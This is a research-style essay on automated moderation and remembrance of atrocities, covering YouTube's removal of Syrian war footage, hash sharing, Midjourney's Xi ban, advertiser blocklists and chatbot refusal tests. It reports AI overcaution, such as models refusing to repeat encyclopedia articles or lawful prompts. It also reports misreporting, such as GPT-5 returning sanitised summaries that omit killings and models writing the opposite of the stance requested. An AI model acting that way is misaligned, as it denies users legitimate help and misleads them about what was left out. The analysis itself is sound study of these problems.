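The tests so far are snapshots, but companies change their models and filters constantly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to track these changes. It uses 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 subjects, chosen because a filter should have little reason to flag encyclopedia text. Every two weeks it asks models to repeat each article. It also submits the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that ChatGPT appears to use on both users' messages and its own answers.

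The table gives the share of articles that each system refused or flagged in summer 2025. The last column covers subjects heavily censored in China, such as the persecution of the Uyghurs.

| System | All articles | Subjects sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

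Of the flags raised by OpenAI's classifier, 81.5% were for violence. The company distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral descriptions in context, which it does not mean to block. But the classifier flagged an article on human rights violations in Turkmenistan and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. It flagged the Chinese subjects more than any other category, again mostly for violence. An American company presumably does not want to protect the Chinese Communist Party's reputation, so this is more likely an accident. An honest account of mass persecution has to describe violence, and the classifier reacts to such descriptions.

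Refusals fell by about two-thirds from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, as OpenAI had announced. Most of the decline was in refusals that cited the length of the article, which made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals but 5% of GPT-5's. Without these cases, both models refused slightly more than 1% of the articles. The explanation was not always convincing. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the article on the persecution of the Uyghurs because it was "very long, detailed, and sensitive", but by early September 2025 it had reproduced longer articles more than 380 times in repeated tests.

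Refusals could also rise without announcement. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues wonder whether this was a response to outside pressure during the war in Gaza. But the topic contained only about ten articles, and GPT-4.1 often answered the same request differently. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such increase.

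Dai and colleagues also left a growing number of partial answers out of GPT-5's low refusal rate. The model might summarize an article in "neutral" language, stop partway through, or offer to repeat the text "with the graphic parts redacted". They warn that such summaries often obscure violence and historical atrocities. They tested only whether models would repeat encyclopedia articles, so extending this finding to survivors' accounts is an inference. If a family asked a chatbot to tidy up a grandmother's testimony for a memorial booklet, it might return a smooth text that left out the killings, and the family would have to compare it with the original to notice.

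## Automated removal of war footage from Syria and Palestine

Syrians filmed much of their civil war themselves, often in places no journalist could reach, and posted videos of air strikes, protests and executions on YouTube. In 2017 YouTube's software for detecting terrorist propaganda began removing large numbers of these videos. YouTube had no known wish to hide what happened in Syria, unlike Chinese platforms, which deliberately delete tributes to June Fourth. In 2025 YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups because of US sanctions.

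### YouTube's change in 2017

In June 2017 YouTube introduced machine learning to flag violent extremist content for human reviewers, according to YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*. In August, YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online* said that the software had more than doubled the number of videos the company removed for violent extremism, and that over 75% of those removed in the previous month had come down before any person flagged them. The figure for September was 83%, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *YouTube says its tech now catches most terrorist videos before humans do* (2017), which also reports that YouTube trained the software on more than a million videos its staff had reviewed.

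According to *Caught in the Net* (2019) by Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, a company trains such a classifier by collecting videos it considers extremist, such as releases by the Islamic State group (ISIS). The software learns what distinguishes them from other videos. Outsiders can't check which features it has learned, because the companies disclose neither the training data nor the software.

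Automated systems could mistake evidence of atrocities for ISIS propaganda because the two can look alike. An ISIS video may contain explosions, corpses, armed men, black flags and people speaking Arabic. A shopkeeper's film of an air strike may contain several of these, and an activist's secret film of an ISIS execution may contain all of them. The films were made for different reasons, which the images alone may not reveal. Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the Syrian Archive, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that AI is "notoriously context-blind" and often can't judge a post's historical, political or linguistic setting (reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2020).

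Human review did not prevent the losses. For years YouTube said a person checked videos flagged as extremist before it removed them. In March 2020, with fewer staff in its offices because of COVID-19, it began removing some content without that check, and it acknowledged that it was removing more videos that might not break its rules.

YouTube also terminated whole channels, which removed even videos nobody had objected to. Al Jaloud and colleagues list the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, the Violation Documentation Center and the Aleppo Media Center among the thousands of Syrian channels affected. One terminated channel belonged to Al-Mutez Billah, a citizen journalist whom ISIS had executed for his work three years earlier, when he was 21. Nobody could get it restored because he was dead, according to *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021), an article by the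 news agency AFP published by Rudaw.

### How much has disappeared

The best figures come from the Syrian Archive, founded in 2014 by the journalist Hadi Al Khatib and now part of a larger organisation, Mnemonic. The Archive copies videos to its own servers and later checks whether the originals are still online. By May 2019, at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations had become unavailable on YouTube, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues, some of whom work for the Archive. These included 381 videos of air strikes on hospitals or other medical facilities.

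Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) gives later figures. The organisation also looked up every Facebook, Twitter and YouTube post that its reports had linked to since 2007 as evidence of abuses.

| Collection | Items | No longer online in April or June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 (21%) |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 (12%) |
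| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 (14%) |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 (8%) |
| Posts cited by Human Rights Watch | 5,396 | 619 (11%) |

Moderation did not cause all these losses, because people also delete their own posts or make them private, sometimes for safety. The error messages Human Rights Watch saw rarely gave a reason. The share is highest for Syrian videos on YouTube, as one would expect if the classifier had learned mainly from ISIS material. But the collections also differ in age and subject, so the comparison is only suggestive.

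On the other hand, the figures leave out videos that YouTube removed and later restored. By March 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, nearly twice as many as were missing from its collection in June 2020. Far more footage had therefore disappeared at some point than the table shows.

By March 2021, almost a quarter of the Syrian Archive's collection was missing from YouTube. According to TIME, the Archive had grown to more than 3.5 million videos by that year, and its staff had authenticated more than 8,000 of them. Mnemonic now counts over 30 million records across all its archives. After Assad's government fell in December 2024, investigators gained access to places they had seen only on film, but they still need the old footage to establish what happened there. The loss rates are more than five years old, and YouTube's classifier may now make fewer or different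 mistakes.

### Hash matching

Once a company has removed a video, it can use hash matching to stop other people from uploading it again. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file to identify it. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist material through what became the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that other companies have since joined.

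One company's mistake can lead others to block a film they never examined. Suppose a member company wrongly classifies a witness's film of an execution as propaganda and adds the film's hash to the shared database. A second company's software calculates the hash of every new upload and checks it against the database. When the witness's cousin tries to post the film there, the software finds a match and can block the film before it appears. Each company may decide for itself how to handle a match, but Human Rights Watch expects small companies to remove matches automatically because they can't afford to review them.

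Correctly removing a video when it is first uploaded can lead to the removal of copies posted as evidence. ISIS may post a film of a killing to recruit followers, while a human rights group posts the same film to identify the killers. If the two files have the same hash, the filter blocks both. Human Rights Watch reports that a copy can get past the filter if someone has shortened it, changed its speed or added explanatory material. The filter may therefore favour a propagandist who keeps re-editing a video over an archivist who posts the untouched original, which is usually the best evidence. Some newer hashes stay similar when a picture changes slightly, so they catch more re-edited propaganda but also more documentaries that include the same scenes.

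The database contained about 300,000 hashes in July 2020. According to GIFCT, it covered roughly 370,000 distinct items by 2022, including 90,000 videos. GIFCT (2025) gives a total of 408,000 images, videos and texts for 2024. One of the database's categories is "Graphic Violence Against Defenseless People", which could describe almost any film of a massacre. The database focuses on groups under UN sanctions, but outsiders can't inspect it to see how much documentation it includes. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

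### Removals that nobody can count

The Syrian Archive can detect the loss of a video only if it has already made a copy. If software removes a video before anyone watches it, archives have no copy and investigators don't know what to ask for. The person who filmed it may be unable to supply another copy because they have lost their phone, gone to prison or died.

YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020. Its automated systems flagged 93.4% of them, and it removed about half of those, some 2.8 million, before anyone had watched them. Many were probably spam, the largest category Human Rights Watch lists. Violent or graphic content made up 11.4% of all removals, and the promotion of violent extremism made up 4.2%. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the unseen videos showed real atrocities.

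YouTube could estimate the number by letting independent experts examine a random sample of its removals. But when Al Jaloud and colleagues wrote their report, no major social media company published its error rate.

### What families, archivists and courts lose

Sarmad Jilane, a close friend of Al-Mutez Billah, told AFP that YouTube had erased "an entire archive of our life". Videos helped him remember which shells fell on a particular day and how people felt. For a family whose relative disappeared, a few seconds of film might be the last evidence of where that person was. Al Jaloud and colleagues describe such posts as "living histories" for some communities abroad, who may have little else from the places they left.

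Archivists depended heavily on YouTube before the removals began. In 2017 Mohammad Al Abdallah, who ran the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, had a database of war videos, 95% of them from the site, according to Texas Public Radio's *YouTube Inadvertently Erases Syrian War Videos In Purge Of Extremist Propaganda* (2017). The New Arab quotes an activist as saying that Syrians were writing their memories "in a third party's book".

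Removing war footage can deprive courts of evidence that no witness could replace. In May 2012 a rebel group in Idlib province, in north-western Syria, executed seven captured government soldiers. The *New York Times* published a video of the killings the following year. Swedish officials later investigated Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a Syrian asylum seeker, for concealing an earlier arrest in Italy, and discovered that he was one of the gunmen in the video. In 2017 a Swedish court sentenced him to life in prison for war crimes.

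Besides the video, posts on Facebook and Twitter helped the court establish where and when the group had captured the soldiers, and that it had killed them only 41 hours later. The timing mattered because Sakhanh claimed to have carried out a lawful sentence after a fair trial. Prosecutors also asked Facebook to verify the posts' metadata, such as the time of upload. Filters for violent extremism are meant to catch videos like this one, which shows seven men being shot. If someone uploaded such a video now, software might remove it before a journalist or a police officer could find it.

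The International Criminal Court has relied on similar material. In August 2017, the same month as YouTube's announcement, it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of killing 33 people or ordering their deaths. The evidence came largely from seven videos on social media, some of which his own unit had posted. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021, before he could stand trial.

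### The case for fast removal

The platforms have strong reasons to remove violent footage quickly. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which he killed 51 people. Every copy of the video that stayed online could spread his message and distress the victims' families. GIFCT used its procedure for coordinating members' responses to such attacks 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024, according to its *Our Impact in 2025*.

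Slow removal of hateful posts has also contributed to atrocities. Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during the campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 740,000 of them into Bangladesh from August 2017. An expert on Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that Facebook was slow to act because it had too few moderators who knew Burmese and because its software could not read a common Burmese font. In this case, better automated moderation might have helped protect people.

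Companies also could not check every upload without software. In 2017 people uploaded more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so watching everything once would have required 24,000 people watching at all times. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that Google aimed to have 10,000 people dealing with content that broke its rules, across all its services, by the end of 2018. YouTube says that in many cases its software is more accurate than people at flagging videos that need to be removed.

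These are good arguments for taking some footage out of public view, and Human Rights Watch accepts them, but they do not justify destroying it. Facebook removed hundreds of pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military in 2018 but kept the data, and in August 2020 it announced that it had given some of the data to UN investigators.

### The Palestinian channels

In September 2025 the US government sanctioned Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, saying they had helped the ICC investigate Israelis without Israel's consent. The court had issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister over alleged war crimes in Gaza. Neither Israel nor the United States is a member of the court, and both reject its jurisdiction in this matter.

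YouTube deleted Al-Haq's channel on 3 October, Al Mezan's on 7 October, and the Palestinian Centre's at about the same time. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 videos across the three channels. The videos included testimony from Palestinians who said Israeli forces had tortured them, an investigation into the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh, and a documentary about children an Israeli strike had killed on a beach.

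The company confirmed to The Intercept that it had deleted the channels because of the sanctions. But it had told Al-Haq that its "content violates our guidelines", and the Palestinian Centre says it received a similar explanation. Anyone who believed these messages would have looked for an offending video and perhaps appealed on that basis, which could not have solved the problem.

Removal under the sanctions depended on who owned a channel, regardless of what its videos contained. Films that the Palestinian groups had made stayed online when they were on other people's YouTube channels. A more accurate classifier would have made no difference to these groups, because classifiers flag videos based on their content.

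YouTube is not known to have restored any of the three channels. Front Line Defenders' *OPT/Israel* (October 2026) stated that the sanctions remained in place and described the lost testimonies as evidence erased from public view. Copies of some videos survive on Facebook, Vimeo and the Internet Archive, but many others appear to be unavailable, and nobody has a complete list of what the channels contained.

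Whether the law required YouTube to delete Al-Haq's channel is disputed. Katherine Gallagher, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights, argues that the statute behind the sanctions specifically exempts information, including videos. YouTube might reply that running a channel for a sanctioned group is a service, which the exemption may not cover. A company could face heavy penalties for wrongly keeping a channel but probably none for wrongly deleting one, so the deletion may be collateral censorship. Front Line Defenders notes that fear and internal company policies can lead businesses to cut off sanctioned groups even when the law does not require it. The email service Mailchimp also closed Al-Haq's account.

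A US court has since limited the sanctions. *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government may not punish Americans for giving the ICC evidence of Israeli war crimes or for sharing information with the three groups. An order in October had protected only the organisations that brought the case. The new ruling may reduce the legal risk of working with the groups, but it does not require YouTube to restore their channels.

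### Possible remedies

Independent copies have worked best so far. In July 2019 Nick Waters of Bellingcat, an investigative website, found an unusually clear video of an air strike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians. The video was gone the next day, and YouTube did not give him a copy, but he later learned that Mnemonic had one. Copies with a documented origin can also help prove that footage is genuine, which matters more now that anyone can generate a fake picture of an atrocity.

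But archivists can save only what they find in time, and a copy may lack metadata that only the platform has. Large collections can also endanger the people in them. Mnemonic opposes indiscriminate preservation because a hostile government that obtained the files could use them to identify witnesses.

**A locked evidence store** would preserve footage that no archivist had seen. Human Rights Watch points to the US system for child sexual abuse images as a model. Companies must remove the images, keep them for a set period and send a copy, with its metadata, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which can hold it indefinitely and alert the police. An independent body could store evidence of war crimes in the same way, out of public view but available to investigators. This would particularly help international investigators, who, unlike national police, can't compel companies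 to hand over material.

War footage is harder to sort than child abuse images, though, because it is often unclear whether a film shows a crime. Someone would have to decide what to keep, how long to keep it and who could see it. US privacy law is another obstacle. Facebook cited it in 2020 when it opposed a request by Gambia, which was suing Myanmar for genocide, to obtain Myanmar officials' deleted posts.

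Since June 2022, European Union law has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order and keep a copy for six months. They must keep it for appeals and terrorism cases, but not for war crimes trials in general, which often begin years later.

Appeals help some people. In the first three months of 2020, Facebook removed 6.3 million items as terrorist propaganda. It received 180,100 appeals in that category and restored 22,900 items in response. It restored another 199,200 without any appeal, so it can evidently find many of its own mistakes when it looks for them. For graphic violence, it restored about a quarter of the items that people appealed over. Publicity also helps. Bernama's *Youtube Restores Pro-Palestinian US Activist’s Account After Backlash* (2026) reports that in February 2026 YouTube rejected an appeal from Guy Christensen, a pro-Palestinian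 American activist, then restored his account after a public backlash. Villagers with few subscribers are unlikely to get that kind of attention.

YouTube already allows some violent footage if the context shows an educational or documentary purpose, and the European law exempts material people share for education, journalism or research. These exemptions are hard to apply before the footage disappears. YouTube could send videos from known archives to specialist reviewers instead of deleting them automatically, but this would protect established groups more than first-time witnesses, who may upload a video without a title. Propagandists would also try to pass as archivists, so the reviewers would need to know the languages and the conflict.

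YouTube deleted the Palestinian channels because of their owners' legal status, so neither this kind of exemption nor an ordinary appeal would have saved them. Clear written permission from the US government for platforms to host their videos would help such groups most. Al-Haq is instead looking for a host outside the United States, where its films would be safer from US sanctions but probably reach fewer people.

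## Restrictions companies adopt for business reasons

Companies sometimes restrict speech even when no law requires it. They may do so to attract customers in a particular country, earn money from advertisers, or avoid a scandal. Midjourney, an American company, let people make pictures of most world leaders with its image generator but blocked pictures of Xi Jinping.

### Midjourney's ban on images of Xi

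Midjourney banned images of Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2022. Its users could make pictures of Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and other leaders, according to Stanley-Becker and Harwell's *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*. Xi was the only world leader it blocked, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023). The ban applied worldwide, so it also covered Americans, who may legally mock him.

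Midjourney's founder, David Holz, explained on the chat service Discord why the company banned images of Xi Jinping. He wanted to "minimize drama", and wrote that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and could endanger users there. He considered their access to Midjourney more important than other users' ability to make satire. Fox News reports that he imposed the ban only after users abused Midjourney.

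None of these accounts mentions an order from the Chinese government. Midjourney seems to have adopted China's limit on its own initiative because it expected trouble otherwise.

Holz's argument has some merit. Midjourney's pictures were public by default, so people in China could have come across satire made by an American, and the authorities might have cut off the service. A ban that covered only Chinese users would not have prevented this. But Holz was giving up other people's speech for access that also benefited his company. Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, objects that such companies enforce China's restrictions even on people not subject to Chinese law. She calls this "reputation management for authoritarian governments" in *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’*.

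Midjourney's ban covered images of Xi Jinping, a living politician, not images of atrocities. Xi was a local official in 1989, so a poster for a June Fourth vigil would not need his face. A poster about the Xinjiang camps might, because he was China's leader when the authorities built them. A detainee's family who held Xi responsible could presumably still have used Midjourney to draw candles or an empty chair, but not to depict him.

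### Whether the ban still stands

Xi was once the only politician Midjourney blocked, but in March 2024 it also began blocking pictures of Biden and Donald Trump before the US presidential election. When the Associated Press asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at the beach, it got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024). A second attempt set off an abuse alert. Holz told users, "I don't really care about political speech," according to Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics*.

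It is unclear whether Midjourney still blocks Xi. In mid-2026 its *Community Guidelines* named no leader, but they prohibited "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" and warned that the service blocks some inputs automatically. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, found the warning still in place on 11 September. The company could therefore keep a ban on Xi, or add one on another leader, without changing its published rules.

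The guidelines also prohibit gore, which they define to include blood and pictures of someone being shot or bombed. An accurate picture of soldiers firing on the crowd in Beijing would break this rule, but so would a picture of any other massacre.

Midjourney's business interest in China has apparently grown since 2022. Jiang's *Midjourney’s fate in China is up in the air* reports that the company's notes from April 2023 referred to an "expansion to China" through the messaging service QQ. In May, an account called Midjourney China invited people to test a local service, but the post soon disappeared. RADII's *Is Midjourney’s Arrival in China Just Fake News?* reports that some users doubted the account was genuine.

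Atlas Cloud's *Youchuan V8.2 Text-to-Image* describes Youchuan, a Chinese service that existed by 2026, as Midjourney's officially authorised platform in China. A vendor's description is weak evidence of the exact arrangement. If this one is correct, Holz's original reason for a worldwide ban has become less convincing, because Chinese users have a separate service that must follow Chinese law, and Midjourney could let everyone else draw Xi without affecting it.

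### Advertisers' keyword lists

News publishers and video makers can lose advertising income when they cover atrocities. Many advertisers don't want their products to appear beside distressing news, so they give an ad-checking company a list of words to avoid. Software scans each page and withholds the advert if it finds a listed word, such as "massacre" or "genocide". The page stays online, but the publisher earns less from it.

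Advertisers commonly use keyword lists to keep their ads off pages containing certain words. In June 2019, 1,085 of the 2,637 advertisers running campaigns with Integral Ad Science, a large ad-checking company, blocked the word "shooting". This blocking can greatly reduce publishers' income. In 2020 Vice Media reported that its coverage of George Floyd's killing by a Minneapolis police officer, and of the protests that followed, earned advertising rates 57% lower than its other news. Vice was campaigning against keyword lists at the time, and some advertisers may have had other reasons to stay away that summer. The Vice articles are a reasonable comparison for coverage of atrocities because they covered a killing and the public mourning for it, though neither figure concerns the words "massacre" or "genocide".

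Suppose an article costs $300 to produce and gets 50,000 views. At a normal rate of $10 per 1,000 views, it earns $500, and the publisher makes a profit of $200. At a rate 57% lower, it earns $215, and the publisher loses $85. An editor who sees this happen repeatedly has a reason to commission fewer articles about massacres, even though nobody has forbidden them. Large newspapers can cover the loss from subscriptions or other advertising, but small outlets run by exiles or survivors often can't.

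Publishers can also keep the subject and change the words. A headline might say "the events in Srebrenica" instead of "the Srebrenica massacre". On video platforms that share advertising income with creators, many creators say "unalive" instead of "kill" or bleep out words they think will cost them money. They often don't know which words the software penalises, so they avoid more than they need to.

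These substitutes resemble the codes that Chinese mourners use for June Fourth, but speakers use them to protect their income rather than to prevent deletion. The harm to remembrance is similar. Someone who searches for "genocide" may not find a video that never uses the word, and a survivor may be insulted to hear that soldiers "unalived" her brother. Vague wording can also help people who deny that a crime took place.

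Newer ad-checking tools use AI to classify pages by subject instead of looking for single words. They could distinguish a film review from a report on a shooting, but they would not necessarily help remembrance, because an advertiser may still want to avoid a page that is correctly identified as being about a massacre.

### Why wrong refusals are cheap

For both Midjourney and the advertisers, blocking too much cost little, while allowing the wrong thing could be expensive. The same imbalance produces collateral censorship. The following example uses invented numbers.

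Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 requests a year to write about a massacre. Students, journalists and mourners send 9,900 of them, and people who want to deny or celebrate the killings send 100. On average, each harmful answer costs the company $5,000 in legal fees, bad publicity and lost contracts, while each wrong refusal costs it $2 because a few annoyed users cancel their subscriptions.

| Policy | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals | Cost to the company |
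|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every request | 100 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Refuse every request | 0 | 9,900 | $19,800 |

If the company can't tell the requests apart, it saves $480,200 by refusing them all. If it can judge each request separately, it will still refuse any with more than about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a harmful answer, and most mourners would have difficulty showing the software that their requests are below that threshold.

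The calculation leaves out the harm a refusal does to the mourner, because the company doesn't pay for it. If each wrong refusal cost the company $100 instead of $2, refusing everything would cost $990,000, and answering everything would be cheaper. Competition, bad publicity about refusals, or a legal limit on them could make wrong refusals more expensive for the company. A filter that could tell mourners from deniers would reduce both kinds of error.

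Liu and colleagues apply this reasoning to developers of language models. A developer may find it cheaper to refuse a broad range of requests than to copy a censor's finer distinctions. The researchers also point out that people can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who made the request sees a refusal. Wrong refusals are therefore less likely to cause a scandal that hurts the developer.

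### Published rules and actual refusals

A company's published rules should help users tell a deliberate policy from an accident. For The Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) compared the rules of eight developers with international standards on free expression. Seven had rules against hate speech and disinformation, but none of them clearly stated what legitimate aim these restrictions served. DeepSeek prohibited content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". Only Mistral listed exactly which groups its hate speech rule protected. The eighth developer, xAI, had no rule on either subject, although it told users not to mislead people about where the chatbot's output came from.

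No company clearly exempted journalists or documentary work from its hate speech rules. Google came closest by saying it might make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, but it did not explain how it would decide. The lack of clear exemptions could affect work with testimony. For example, a radio station called Tutsi "cockroaches" before and during the genocide in Rwanda. A teacher who wanted to translate a transcript of its broadcasts would not be able to tell from most of these rules whether a chatbot would be allowed to help.

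In August and September 2025, the team also tested what the models would write by giving each one 64 lawful but controversial prompts in English. Twenty-four asked for the arguments behind a view, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The table shows the share each model accepted.

| Model | Developer | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
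| Llama 4 | Meta | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 75% | 40% | 53% |

DeepSeek and GPT-5 refused equally often, but they refused different kinds of requests. Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as June Fourth or the treatment of the Uyghurs. The Western models refused only requests for Facebook posts. They may have been avoiding anything that looked like campaigning, which is easier to explain as caution about a company's reputation.

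Comparison with an earlier test also suggests that developers have considerable freedom. Between February 2024 and the 2025 test, Anthropic's models went from accepting 36% of prompts to 73%, and Google's from 46% to 91%. The second test had more prompts, so the figures are not exactly comparable. The team submitted each prompt only once and chose the subjects itself.

In a companion chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University ran a larger, automated test that turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked models to argue each side. None of the models refused outright, but some wrote the opposite of what the user wanted. When asked for a social media post answering "no" to a question, GPT and DeepSeek each answered "yes" 22% of the time. The first test counted such contradictions as refusals, which is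 one reason the two sets of results look so different.

Greene and Shapiro attribute the differences between models to the companies' design choices, because they think large developers use similar training data. That is plausible, but no company in the report disclosed its data. The published summary of their findings also did not single out atrocities. Someone who asked for a post accusing an army of a massacre would at least notice if the chatbot defended the army instead.

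### Telling business motives from state control

Several tests can help outsiders judge whether a restriction comes from a company's own interests or from a state. The table applies them to Midjourney's ban, advertisers' lists and, for contrast, DeepSeek's block on questions about June Fourth.

| Test | Midjourney's ban on Xi | Advertisers' keyword lists | DeepSeek's block on June Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
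| Does a law require it? | No known law or order | No | Yes, in effect |
| Does it apply to users in every country? | Yes | Depends on the advertiser | Yes, as far as tests show |
| Does it treat similar subjects in other countries alike? | No, in 2022 and 2023 | Largely | No |
| Do published rules mention it? | No | Rarely | Only as broad categories |
| Do users get notice and an appeal? | Notice, but no appeal in the guidelines | Readers get neither | Often neither |
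| Can people use a rival without the restriction? | Yes | Publishers often can't | Yes abroad, but not among approved services in China |

A legal duty is the strongest evidence of state control, but control can exist without one. Officials can apply pressure informally, and a company can anticipate what they want. Midjourney had a business reason for its ban, but China's treatment of satire determined what it banned.

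Whether a restriction is the same across countries is informative only if one separates where users are from what they ask about. Midjourney and DeepSeek both imposed their restrictions on users abroad, so users' location does not distinguish the two cases, but the subject is more revealing. A company that simply disliked political satire would also have blocked satire of Biden and Putin. By contrast, Midjourney's gore rule applies equally to massacres in China and elsewhere, as one would expect of an ordinary content rule.

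Published rules, notice to users and a right of appeal are weaker evidence of why a restriction was adopted, because private companies can be secretive and states can publish their demands. These safeguards matter more to the person affected, who can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

The availability of a rival service affects how much harm a restriction does more than it reveals why a company adopted it. Someone who could not draw Xi Jinping with Midjourney in late 2022 could use Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. A news outlet that loses advertising because of blocklists has fewer options, because advertisers choose the blocklists and a few ad-checking companies apply them across many sites.

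### A company's right to choose

Private companies have a good argument for deciding what their systems produce. A newspaper may reject a poem, and few people would want a government to make it print one. The same freedom lets a developer stop its system from writing Holocaust denial, even where denial is legal. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) defends this freedom using two US Supreme Court decisions. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) protected video games as speech, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated a platform's selection of posts as expression.

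Courts have not settled how far these decisions apply to chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. A company may have a weaker claim to be expressing itself when none of its employees chose or read the words.

The main reply is that a few developers supply the models behind a very large number of apps, so a restriction in one model's weights can reappear in many of them. A poet rejected by one newspaper, by contrast, can try another. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that companies may shape their own services, but argue that the companies' refusals also shape public debate and that companies should respect human rights standards.

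Their results suggest that this reply is stronger for some systems than for others. Three of the eight chatbots accepted at least 95% of the prompts, so people refused by one chatbot could have used another if they had known which to try. The argument would be much stronger if the leading developers all adopted the same cautious rule, or if users could not see that an answer was incomplete.

### The FTC's proposed rule on distorted answers

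The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has proposed treating hidden distortion of AI answers as a form of deception. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to approve a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency released on 7 July with a comment period ending 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

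The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the reasoning. AI companies have led customers to expect systems that try to answer accurately and do what the user wants, so a company may be deceiving them if it secretly steers answers towards an aim they would not expect. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aim, though a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

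Suppose an American company trained its chatbot to leave the killings out of its answers about June Fourth because it hoped to sell products in China. If it told nobody, this could count as deception under the proposal, but that is uncertain because the FTC emphasises ideological aims and the company's aim would be commercial. An open refusal, like Midjourney's error message, would be harder to challenge because users can see that they didn't get what they asked for.

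A foreign government's influence on the training text is a different problem, since the company may not have intended it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, Russia and Iran, wants the FTC to cover this too. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) proposes that chatbots label answers that rely heavily on sources controlled by hostile states. This would be practical when a chatbot searches the web and can list the pages it used, but much harder when the influence comes from training, because developers generally can't trace an answer to particular training documents.

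The FTC's example of a deceptive practice could hinder memorial speech. It describes a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices". Google's Gemini produced a distortion of this kind in February 2024, when it drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people, apparently because of instructions meant to make its pictures more diverse. Such pictures misrepresent who the perpetrators were. But Free Press (2026), an American media advocacy group, objects to the FTC's example and uses slavery to explain why. Many accurate accounts of the past describe historical injustices, and a developer might fear that an official would mistake an accurate answer for an ideological one.

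The same fear could discourage developers from correcting propaganda, for example by filtering training text as the makers of TildeOpen did. A developer that did this for June Fourth or Bucha would be trying to make its model's answers more accurate, but a hostile official could call the change ideological. Disclosure would reduce the risk, though Arnold & Porter expects companies to complain that terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives" are undefined.

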